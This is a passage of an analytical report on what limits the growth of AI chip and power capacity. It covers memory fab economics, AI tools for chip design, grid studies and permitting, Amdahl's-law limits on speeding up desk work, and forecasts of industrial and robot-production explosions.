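A buyer that builds its own fab still has to wait for tools. Musk's staff have asked established toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times, according to Newswav's *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. Terafab would add clean-room space, which is scarce in 2026 and 2027, but it would open about when Patel expects EUV machines to become the bottleneck. Its main advantage is that its owners have no existing chip sales to protect, so they have no reason to worry about lower prices. Large, early orders from Terafab could also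 give toolmakers a reason to expand.

### Whether suppliers are too cautious

Events since 2023 support the buyers' case for faster expansion. Memory makers cut investment shortly before the largest boom in their history, and ASML raised its production plans repeatedly in 2026. Forecasters previously expected memory supply to catch up with demand in 2028, but Micron no longer gives a date.

But a shortage in 2026 doesn't guarantee customers for a fab that opens in 2029. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that memory accounts for about 35% of capital spending on AI infrastructure, and warns that high prices could act as a tax on data centres and drive away makers of phones and cars. Chinese memory makers may expand faster than expected. All three big companies are also building fabs that will reach full output at around the same time, which is how earlier gluts began.

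Buyers and suppliers could agree about future demand and still disagree about how much to build. Suppose the $30 billion fab makes 50,000 memory wafers a month. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, one year's output would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of AI chips. Patel says a gigawatt rents for roughly $10 billion a year at a gross margin of about 35%, so those chips would earn a gross profit of about $12 billion a year, or $60 billion over five years. The memory maker gains at most $9 billion from the same year's output. If both put the chance of continued strong demand at 60%, the buyer would want the fab built, but the supplier would break even or lose money in the less favourable cases above.

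The buyer's gain is overstated, because memory isn't the only part in short supply and more chips would lower rents. But it is so much larger than the supplier's gain that the buyer could cover the whole $4.5 billion loss in a bad year and still come out ahead. I think the suppliers' caution is reasonable for them but too great for the AI industry as a whole, and that contracts have so far closed only part of this gap.

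### What money can speed up

As with turbines, a higher bid for memory mostly moves a buyer up the queue. Samsung expects the industry to invest much more in 2027, but says this can add little to memory output in 2028 because new fabs take so long (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). SK Hynix isn't short of cash either, as it plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, partly from a one-off investment gain, and to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026.

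Companies can shorten lead times by spending money on capacity before they know they need it. Van Gerven reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the pandemic boom, so it prepared extra capacity that it could activate later. That is one reason it can now expand so quickly.

SK Hynix is doing something similar with buildings by constructing the shells of its new fabs earlier than planned. It will open the clean rooms in stages and install tools only as demand requires. In the example above, an empty $6 billion building would cost about $0.8 billion a year, less than a fifth of the loss on a half-idle fab. With the building ready, production could start about a year and a half after a customer signs, as at Taylor, rather than more than three years after.

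An empty factory building would still need tools, and a new order for an EUV machine takes about two years. Buyers who want a faster response would have to pay for reserved tool slots as well as empty buildings. Ten spare buildings would cost about $60 billion to build and $8 billion a year to keep, which the largest AI companies could afford together. Finding enough construction workers to build all ten at once would be harder.

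## What AI has shortened so far in design, planning and permitting

Much of the design, planning and permitting for chips, fabs and power plants is desk work, and AI tools already do some of it faster than people can. Most figures on the time saved come from the companies that sell the tools, and many count working hours on a single task. A project opens sooner only if that task is on its critical path.

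### Chip layout

A chip designer has to decide where to put the macros, which are large ready-made blocks of the circuit, such as memory. Their positions affect the length of the wires and therefore the chip's speed and power use. There are far too many possible arrangements to try them all.

Google's researchers trained a neural network to place macros, the large circuit blocks on a chip, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The network places one macro at a time on a grid. Once all are placed, software scores the layout on wire length, density and crowding, and training adjusts the network to favour layouts that score well. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. A 2021 article in *Nature* reported that the method produced a layout in under six hours. Google now calls the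 method AlphaChip and says it has used it for several generations of its TPUs.

Other researchers dispute how good the method is, partly because Google has never released all the code and data. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with several alternatives. Google's side replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues' original test skipped the pre-training in which the network learns from other chips, used too little computing power and relied on older manufacturing processes. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test with Google's pre-trained network, twice the recommended amount of training and a 7-nanometre process.

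They used three chip designs in three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in total. One rival method was simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre layout. Other rivals included layouts by human experts and a commercial program from Cadence, which makes chip design software. Commercial software then finished wiring each layout and measured the result. The table gives the figures for one of the larger designs, a four-core processor.

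| Method | Hours | Processor-hours | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Total signal delay beyond the limit, in nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 64 | 21,507 | 100 | 1,487 |
| Simulated annealing | 11 | 896 | 87 | 3,013 |
| Cadence's program | 0.33 | 2.6 | 70 | 356 |
| Human experts | under 12 | – | 78 | 322 |

In the nine cases, annealing usually gave shorter wires but worse timing than AlphaChip. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their computers trained the network about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's would have. On Google's machines, the 64 hours would fall to about 25, still far longer than Cadence's 20 minutes.

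The comparison makes it hard to credit AlphaChip with a large time saving, although it doesn't measure how well the method works inside Google, which can pre-train it on private designs. The human experts needed less than 12 hours for each test design, so even an instant layout would have saved less than half a day. The *Nature* article describes this stage as months of work on real chips, probably because engineers have to redo the layout whenever the rest of the design changes. Faster layout helps more in those cases, but conventional software also provides it.

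### Verification and AI agents

Designers also spend much of their time verifying that a circuit does what they intended before anyone makes it. Cadence and its main rival, Synopsys, sell AI agents that write circuit descriptions and tests for them, and look for the causes of failures. The companies advertise productivity gains based on their own and their customers' reports. These gains are mostly savings in engineers' hours, and no independent measurement shows how much sooner a finished design reaches the fab.

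AI may save the most time by catching design mistakes. If engineers discover a serious fault only in finished chips, they have to correct the design, make new masks and wait roughly two months for new wafers. An AI agent that finds the fault before manufacturing avoids that whole delay, even if it doesn't speed up any individual task.

Faster design brings better chips to market sooner, but it doesn't give TSMC more wafers to sell. If each chip generation doubles computing per watt and a new one arrives every 24 months, computing per watt grows 41% a year. If AI tools cut the interval to 21 months, growth would rise to 49%. Chip designers could achieve this only if memory, packaging and the fab's manufacturing process were also ready three months earlier.

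### Masks and the yield ramp

Light blurs as it passes through or reflects off a mask, so a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong pattern. Software therefore calculates distorted mask shapes that print the correct pattern on the wafer. This takes a great deal of computing, because an advanced chip needs dozens of masks, each with billions of shapes.

Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this calculation from ordinary processors to graphics processors. Nvidia claims this makes it 40 times faster, so a mask that used to take two weeks can be ready overnight. But Nvidia sells the processors, and no outside group has published a comparison. Most of the gain comes from faster hardware and rewritten software, not AI.

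Faster mask calculation probably saves less than two weeks on a new chip, because a fab can start on a wafer once it has the masks for the first layers and calculate later masks while the wafer is being processed. Someone still has to make and inspect each mask. Engineers may benefit more from trying elaborate mask shapes that were previously too slow to calculate, since these can print more accurately and raise the yield.

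In the yield ramp, AI systems sort images of defects and search production data for the machine or step that caused them. This can reduce the number of rounds engineers need, though it can't move wafers through the fab any faster. For example, a ramp with eight rounds of two months each takes 16 months. Better analysis might cut that to six rounds and save four months, even if the analysis itself never took more than a few days. Chipmakers rarely publish yield data, so outsiders can't tell whether AI has reduced the number of rounds.

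A related task is reviewing changes to a fab's manufacturing process. A review board checks the experiments and test wafers, which normally takes nine to 12 months. In *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, the consultancy McKinsey says AI can cut this by up to 20%, or about two months, by using earlier changes to suggest how many batches to test and which measurements matter most. McKinsey also says automated checks cut a failed machine's idle time by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, and raise equipment throughput by 3–5%.

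McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, and it gives no data to check them against. A 3–5% gain would matter if it applied to the scarcest machines. Across 300 EUV machines, it would add as much capacity as 9 to 15 new ones. The gain would not increase a fab's output if it applied to a machine that spends part of its time waiting for wafers.

### Planning the construction of a fab

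Scheduling software can search thousands of possible orders of work on a building site for one that is faster or cheaper. A planner enters how many cranes and workers the site has, when materials will arrive and which tasks depend on others. The software revises the plan when something goes wrong.

McKinsey reports that the builders of one large North American fab used such software to find more than 90 improvements and cut their timeline by two months, or 10%, and their costs by 12%. This claim is more useful than most because it is about calendar time. But McKinsey sells this kind of service and doesn't name the fab, and it is unclear whether the fab opened two months early or only its planned schedule was shortened. Nobody can observe how long the project would have taken without the software.

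By Exyte's figures, construction takes 11 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan. Even at face value, the time saved by the software would close less than a fifth of that gap. Samsung's fab in Taylor waited between six months and two years for customers, a delay that a better building schedule would not have shortened.

Builders also use detailed digital models of the fab. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*, an engineer from the construction company Bechtel says all its sites have tablets that overlay the planned pipes and ducts on a live view of the building, so workers can see a mismatch before they install the next part. Ricky To of Exyte says the models are so big that his staff have to split them and load each piece separately, which is slow where the internet connection is poor. Robots can scan the finished work and compare it with the model, but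 To calls this "extremely, extremely slow".

None of these builders gives a measured saving in months. Moving labour from the site to outside factories seems the change most likely to shorten construction, because factory work can go on while crews are still pouring foundations. Jacobs, an engineering company, says its customers used to do 20–30% of the labour away from the site and now aim for 50% or more. Digital models help because every module has to fit when it arrives, but they don't remove the work of building the modules.

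### Automated interconnection studies

The clearest large speed-up is in the studies grid operators carry out before letting a power plant connect. Much of this work is repetitive and suits software. The new tools are mostly conventional simulation and automation, although vendors and officials often call them AI.

MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, uses a program called SUGAR from Pearl Street Technologies. FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to grid operators that the program had repeated a large group study in 10 days and reached "largely similar results". The manual study had taken nearly two years, according to pv magazine's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* reports that, in another MISO test, SUGAR identified more than 99%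 of the overloads and other problems that MISO's existing software had found.

These results come from the grid operator and a regulator, so they are stronger evidence than the vendor's own claims. In *MISO-Pearl Street Collaboration*, Pearl Street Technologies promises first-phase results up to 200 times faster. Going from two years to 10 days is a speed-up of about 73 times, and even that overstates the software's contribution. The two years probably included time spent waiting for data, consulting developers and starting again after withdrawals, whereas the software repeated the study after all of that was over.

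Developers have not yet seen a similar drop in their waiting time. MISO accepted no new group of requests in 2024 while it automated its studies, according to RTO Insider's *Pearl Street Technologies*. It also delayed its review of 123 gigawatts of 2023 requests until 2025, according to pv magazine's *Software will complete first-stage interconnection studies in one day, firm says* (2024). RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)* later reported that the 2022 and 2023 groups had fallen behind schedule again as MISO worked to produce results with the new process.

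The delays may be a one-time effect of changing systems. According to S&P Global, MISO wants to shorten its study process from three to four years in early 2025 to one year by the 2028 group of projects. It has also limited how many gigawatts can enter the queue each year, so if it meets the goal, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from software and how much from the limit.

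The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) is working with Hitachi on a similar system. The target, according to T&D World's *SPP and Hitachi Partner to Develop Advanced AI Solution* (2025), is to cut analysis time by up to 80%, which would save at most 96 days on a 120-day study. SPP's backlog goes back much further than that, and its list of active and pending groups for early 2026 still included one from 2018.

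A rule change may do more for new projects. Under a process that FERC approved in 2026, SPP will publish places on the grid with spare or planned capacity where developers can apply to connect, instead of waiting to learn from each study where the grid is full. In *FERC approves SPP consolidated generator interconnection and transmission planning process*, White & Case expects developers to get an agreement in under a year, a forecast that doesn't depend on AI.

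### Google's work with PJM

In April 2025, PJM announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on AI tools for planning new connections, which PJM (2025) described as an addition to its existing automation. One tool, HyperQ, checks applications for errors. An application can run to 6,000 pages and must prove, among other things, that the developer controls the land and has financing. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* says HyperQ takes minutes for checks that normally take weeks, but Google paid for that article, and PJM has not published its own measurement.

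Tapestry is also building a single model of PJM's grid. Engineers currently keep several models for different purposes and have to enter every change in each one. A shared model should save work and prevent mistakes, but neither company has said how much time it saves.

*Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (PJM, 2026) gives these average study lengths for the first group under PJM's reformed process.

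| Phase | Projects | Average days for the system impact study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306 | 120 |
| 2 | 216 | 183 |
| 3 | 130 | 152 |

The three averages add up to 455 days, or about 15 months. They are a baseline for judging the new tools, because the first phase began in January 2024, more than a year before PJM announced its work with Google. HyperQ does its checking before these studies start, so it would not shorten them directly. The first group it could visibly affect is probably the one whose application window closed in April 2026.

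Some projects have waited much longer than 15 months. According to PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results* (2026), developers who applied between October 2020 and March 2021 received their second-phase results in June 2026. PJM spent most of those five years clearing its backlog and changing its rules. Checking their applications in minutes would have saved them only a few weeks.

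Faster studies can't speed up the about 54 gigawatts of projects that have already finished PJM's studies and have an agreement or the offer of one. PJM says their timing now depends on permits, supply chains and financing.

### Drafting environmental reviews

The US Department of Energy funds PermitAI, a set of tools that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing for environmental reviews. One tool searches more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of federal reviews, according to PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). An official can use it to see how another agency handled a similar project.

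PNNL and OpenAI also tested whether AI agents can write parts of an environmental impact statement. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, describes 102 tasks that 19 experts created from published statements. In each task, the agent receives instructions and source documents and drafts one section of a statement. Three AI models graded the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct and 4 means mostly correct. The experts graded drafts for 25 of the tasks.

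| Agent | Average minutes per draft | Overall grade from AI models | Grade for accuracy from AI models | Overall grade from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI | 8 | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | 14 | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 |

The agents wrote clearly but often got facts wrong, put data in the wrong place or cited sources incorrectly. The experts' grades are somewhat generous, because each agent wrote five drafts per task and the experts saw only the one that the AI models had ranked highest. An OpenAI employee helped write the study, but a competitor got the best results, so favouritism is not an obvious problem. The agents ran on 2025 models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

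OpenAI (2026) says the experts saw potential to save one to five working hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. This is an estimate, as nobody timed officials with and without the tool. If five hours is 15% of the work on a long subsection, the whole subsection takes about 33 hours. An agent can produce a draft in ten minutes, but the experts would still expect to spend about 28 hours on the subsection, presumably because they have to check the facts and make the judgments themselves.

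Drafting is also only part of a review. Impact statements took 4.5 years on average in the 2010s. If drafting took a third of that time, cutting it by 15% would shorten the review by less than three months. OpenAI nevertheless expects approval times to fall "from months to weeks", which would require agencies to speed up nearly every other part of the review.

### Tools that agencies are buying

In June 2026, a federal council that coordinates permits announced about $14 million for AI tools at three agencies, with the largest share, $7.1 million, going to the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps expects to save 42,000 working hours a year, the equivalent of about 21 full-time employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). If staff spend those hours on other applications, the backlog will shrink. The estimate doesn't include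 how many days an applicant would save.

Another agency, which handles broadband projects, expects the tool to take three to 60 calendar days off an environmental assessment. Federal law allows one year for an assessment, so the saving could range from almost nothing to about a sixth of that time. All of these savings are forecasts.

Many of the planned improvements don't need advanced AI. Emily Domenech, who runs the council, told Bloomberg Government that the government could have made some of them a decade ago, such as replacing PDFs with online forms. Coast Guard staff still copy information by hand from bridge permit applications, and make mistakes doing so. Agencies can make many easy gains by replacing old paperwork methods, but they can make them only once. Different agencies also store their records in incompatible ways, which people at a PNNL workshop named as a barrier to using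 AI more widely.

The tools speed up federal reviews, but fabs mainly need state and local approvals, as do data centres that burn gas on private land. Federal reviews matter more for transmission lines across federal land and data centres built on it.

Software also cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. If the public has 30 days to comment on a draft permit, the agency has to wait 30 days even if it wrote the draft in an afternoon. Software can still save time before the comment period, by helping to write the draft, and after it, by helping to sort and answer the comments.

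### Errors and court challenges

AI also makes it easier to submit bad documents. According to slides from a 2026 conference of environmental professionals, published by NAEP, agencies already receive AI-written reports with invented citations, wrong references to regulations and text that could describe any site. An official who finds an invented citation has to check the rest of the report, which can take longer than reading a carefully written one.

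Mistakes that survive the review can lead to a lawsuit. Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting* says that opponents of a project may also attack the agency's use of AI itself. The law firm advises companies to make sure agencies document and supervise that use. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a similar warning from former officials that courts might overturn regulations written with AI. Domenech is less worried, because federal employees still review the substance and make the decision.

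A small increase in legal risk can cancel out the time AI saves. If AI takes 60 days off a review and losing in court would delay the project by a year, the developer loses time on average once AI raises the chance of a court loss by more than about 16 percentage points. For a tool that saves only ten days, the threshold is about 2.7 percentage points.

An agent that reuses old reviews could copy its reasoning from one that a judge had rejected. PermitAI doesn't record whether a past review relied on outdated information or was challenged in court, according to Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up*. The centre campaigns on environmental issues, but it says PermitAI's own presenters acknowledged the gap.

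Shortcuts in permitting can go wrong even without AI, as a case from Nevada shows. The Department of the Interior approved the first data centre on federal land by relying on a review of a solar power plant instead of doing a new one. In September 2026, an appeals board within the department put the approval on hold because environmental groups were likely to show that relying on that review broke the law, as Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* reports. The department may now have to do a new review anyway.

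AI could also make approvals less vulnerable to lawsuits. Opponents often argue that an agency ignored relevant information or comments, according to the Congressional Research Service. A tool that found every substantial comment and checked that the agency had answered it would remove one common ground for lawsuits. But opponents can also use AI, and may send in more comments for the agency to answer.

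Governments have saved more time by changing what they require. The Bureau of Land Management has approved several mines without publishing a draft impact statement, according to E&E News' *‘Test case’ for NEPA*. This removes a stage of the review, whereas an AI agent would only have written the draft faster. The public also has less chance to point out mistakes before the decision, so more disputes may go to court.

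### When a faster step moves the opening date

If TSMC had received the permit for its third Arizona fab a month earlier, it could probably have started construction a month earlier. A month saved on the paperwork for its second fab would have made no difference, because the finished building had to wait for its tools.

A faster grid study can save some power plants much more time than others. Suppose a developer applies to connect a gas plant at the end of 2026 and orders a turbine the same day. With a four-year study and the recent median of 35 months from agreement to operation, the plant opens in November 2033. If software and new rules cut the study to one year, the connection could be ready in November 2030. But the turbine doesn't arrive until the end of 2031, and the remaining construction takes another year. The plant therefore opens in December 2032, so cutting three years from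 the study saves 11 months.

A solar plant doesn't have to wait for a turbine, so its developer would gain the full three years from a faster study. With the same study times and the same 35 months of contracts, permits and construction afterwards, the plant would open in November 2030 instead of November 2033. Even an instant study could save only one more year, because those 35 months would remain.

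## Whether far more capable AI could shorten the rest

A far more capable AI could do all the desk work in a project almost instantly, but crews would still have to pour the concrete and wafers would still have to pass through the fab. If desk work makes up a share s of the critical path and AI does it k times faster, then

new duration = old duration × (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

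### What remains when desk work takes no time

Exyte's 38-month lead time for an American fab consists of 14 months for permits and design and 24 for construction. If the first 14 months are all desk work, the share of the lead time spent on desk work, s, is 14/38, or 37%.

| Speed of desk work | Permits and design (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 14 | 24 | 38 |
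| Twice as fast | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.4 | 24 | 25.4 |
| Instant | 0 | 24 | 24 |

An AI that works ten times as fast as people would bring the lead time within six weeks of its minimum, so one that works a hundred or a million times as fast could save at most six more weeks.

Some of the 14 months is probably not desk work. If public comment periods, site measurements and other waits that software can't shorten take up six of them, doing the desk work ten times faster would cut the total from 38 months to about 31. Doing it instantly would cut the total to 30.

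The 38 months probably end when the builder hands over the building. At Taylor, Samsung planned about eight months from the first tools to a full trial, and raising the yield over eight two-month rounds would add another 16. Doing the desk work instantly would save at most 23% of the 62-month total.

Better analysis could also reduce the number of rounds in the ramp, an effect the formula does not include. Finishing in four rounds instead of eight would save another eight months.

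### The argument that chip production would barely speed up

A sceptic can accept that AI will do all digital office work at ten times human speed and still expect little change in chip production. This AI would plan building sites, analyse defects and train technicians, but it couldn't speed up the steps that take time for physical reasons.

Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New machines have to run for weeks or months before some of their faults appear, and reliability trials have to stress chips long enough to show which will fail early. The air in a new clean room takes time to become clean enough. Toolmakers' suppliers also have slow processes, such as making mirrors for EUV machines.

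Simulation can't easily replace test wafers. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change in the 50th may cause a defect in the 350th. Some defects appear only when a fab processes large numbers of wafers. The sensors may not record what caused them, so even far more capable AI might lack the data to find the cause.

Robots would add little inside an advanced fab, because automated systems already carry the wafers. People mainly maintain and repair the machines. A chipmaker would want months of testing before it let a robot work on an EUV machine, because fitting the wrong seal could be extremely expensive.

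On this view, capacity for advanced chips might grow 20–30% faster, for example by 17 or 18% a year instead of 14%. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If AI makes every new fab ready eight months sooner, chipmakers reach each level of capacity eight months earlier. With growth of 14% a year, they have about 9% more capacity at any given time. If that gain arrives over three years, growth averages about 17% in those years and then falls back to 14%.

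This calculation assumes that chipmakers start the same number of fabs as before. They could also raise output by starting more at once, if they had the money, the workers and, above all, the EUV machines.

### Three feedback loops

The Oxford research institute Forethought expects much larger effects, because AI could help make the chips that then run more and better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three such feedback loops. The table gives their potential in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by any gains from better software.

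| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress speeds up | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: AI improves training methods and data | About 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips and processes | Many months to change production and make the chips | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production: AI and robots build and run fabs | Years to build a fab | about 80% | 100,000-fold |

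Progress in a feedback loop speeds up if doubling the work put in more than doubles the output. The next doubling then takes less time because it can draw on more than twice as much output. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

Forethought thinks chip production is the feedback loop most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories. It is also the slowest to start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves, so AI progress at first continues at about its 2020–2024 pace while new fabs are being built.

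Improving chip technology partly avoids that wait, because a better design gets more computing power out of the same wafers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investment therefore doubled a little over four times while computing power doubled 20 times, which is nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment.

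Adding far more AI researchers would probably not achieve the same return as past investment, because that investment paid for experiments as well as ideas, and AI makes only the ideas easier to produce. Forethought also estimates that the current kind of chip can improve only about a hundredfold, and the full millionfold gain would require computers that work very differently.

Even if AI could design a chip instantly, making it would take months. The first wafers spend about two months in the fab, a corrected version takes another two, and volume production and packaging take about four. Not counting the time to make masks, a new generation could arrive roughly every eight months, three times as often as on a 24-month cycle, although each generation might bring a smaller improvement.

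### From better-run factories to robots that build robots

AI could also raise physical output before it has capable robots, by telling people what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI gives each of them advice and coordinates whole factories. It multiplies three gains:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10

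The first factor is based partly on studies finding that a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as average firms. The third is based on the assumption that office workers replaced by AI take manual jobs.

The most advanced chip factories would get little of this tenfold gain. TSMC, ASML and Zeiss are already among the best-run companies in their fields, so they can't triple their output by catching up with the leaders. Also, a chip factory's output depends mainly on its machines. If its EUV machines already run 90% of the time, better-directed staff can raise output by at most about a tenth. The gain could be much larger on a building site, where labour matters more.

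Once robots can do all physical work, they can build more robots and the factories that make them. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double.

The first estimate starts from American manufacturers, which produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment they have. If they put all of that value into more buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. AI might shorten this to a year or less by directing the work better.

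The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But robot makers would also need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build within weeks. This raises the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers and managers could then bring it down to about one year.

These numbers are rough, and another passage in the same note concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

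### What input-output tables imply

Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving reaches a similar estimate from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.

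If a machine shop owns $100 million of equipment, makes $70 million of new equipment a year and loses $10 million to wear, it can grow 60% a year by keeping everything it makes. The tables allow the same calculation for a whole economy, in which steelmakers need machines, machine builders need steel and both need electricity. The result is the fastest growth the economy can sustain by reinvesting all its output.

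Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds costs and delays one at a time. The table shows its growth rates as doubling times, for factories that run day and night except for maintenance and similar needs.

| What the calculation includes | Months for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 |
| Plus costlier mining and the replacement of fossil fuels | 12 |
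| Plus average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for buildings | 14 |
| Plus consumption by people | 26 |

Long construction times slow this economy less than one might expect. With an average equipment delay of about five weeks, the economy doubles in 11 months if new buildings are ready at once, and in 17 months if money spent on buildings is tied up for an average of two years before they are ready. Because builders buy materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so a two-year delay corresponds to a four-year project. If every building took as long as a new fab, the economy would double in about a year and a half.

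Today's economy would need years to reach that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder estimates that after AGI arrives, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. But the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and better production methods could cut the economy's eventual doubling time to between four and eight months.

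Readers who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that production of the most advanced chips could keep up. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment needed by the economy it describes, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by starting more production at once. Binder had not studied the question in detail and acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

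EUV machines look like such a bottleneck. Chipmakers will have about 645 by the end of 2029 if ASML delivers what it plans. To double that in 2030, ASML would have to deliver another 645 that year, about six times its planned output.

One commenter pointed out that production of older chips might be much easier to expand. Robots could use these chips for many tasks, so factories, mines and power plants could multiply for some time before the supply of advanced AI chips caught up.

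### Which waits are really fixed

Many of the physical delays are shorter than they look, or needn't hold up the rest of the project. The American figure of 24 months for construction is well above any physical minimum, since Taiwanese builders take 13. If American builders matched that pace and desk work went ten times as fast, the 38-month American project would take a little over 14 months. This would require nearly twice as many workers on the site, but no robots or new kinds of concrete.

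Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, but builders can usually continue long before then, and they can have parts cast and cured off site. ASML's plan to shorten its cycle time suggests that even the most complex machines could be built somewhat faster.

A chipmaker could also start production before its reliability trials end and throw away the chips if the trials fail. Drug companies took this risk in 2020 when they made Covid vaccines before the trials had finished. The chip trials would take just as long, but production would no longer have to wait for them.

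Test wafers are harder to speed up, but they spend part of their two months in the fab waiting for machines, and a chipmaker can move urgent ones to the front of each queue. This delays other wafers, though a new fab has few customer wafers to delay.

The next table starts from the 62 months above and adds these changes one at a time, so each row includes the changes in the rows before it.

| Change | Months from permits to full output |
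|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Desk work ten times as fast | 49 |
| Yield ramp in four rounds instead of eight | 41 |
| Construction at the Taiwanese pace | 30 |
| Test wafers back in one month instead of two | 26 |

The one-month wafer processing time and the shorter ramp are guesses, and six months of waiting required by law would raise the last figure to about 32 months. Even so, highly capable AI and night shifts could plausibly halve the time to build and start up an American fab. Cutting it to six months would require a different way of making chips.

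EUV machines have a lead time of about two years. If a building were ready after little more than 14 months, the chipmaker would still have to wait for the machines unless it had ordered them well before applying for permits.

### How soon robots could arrive in large numbers

Robots would make round-the-clock construction easier, but manufacturers would first have to build enough of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to last, because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

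The forecast assumes that robots suddenly become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, and that ordinary human managers and engineers are in charge. It leaves out any help robots could give in making more robots.

Robot factories would have to be built first. They would resemble car factories, and Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière expect construction to take six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

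Parts are the other limit, especially precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Today's suppliers could make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need to be accurate to micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require a clean room.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely Denain and Rivière consider it |
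|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if makers of reducers expand aggressively |
| Over 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

80,000 Hours suggests a far higher figure: the world's car factories, once converted, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. That may be possible eventually, but on Denain and Rivière's figures the factories would run out of reducers long before reaching that output.

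Even under the lowest forecast, there would be plenty of robots to build fabs. A large fab takes about 35 million hours of work. A robot working 150 hours a week at human speed would work 8,400 hours in 13 months, so about 4,200 robots could replace the whole crew. A production run of 1.5 million could staff more than 350 such sites. The number of robots therefore matters far less than whether they can lay pipes and connect tools as well as people.

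Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly factories have responded to sudden demand. American fighter plane output grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier value.

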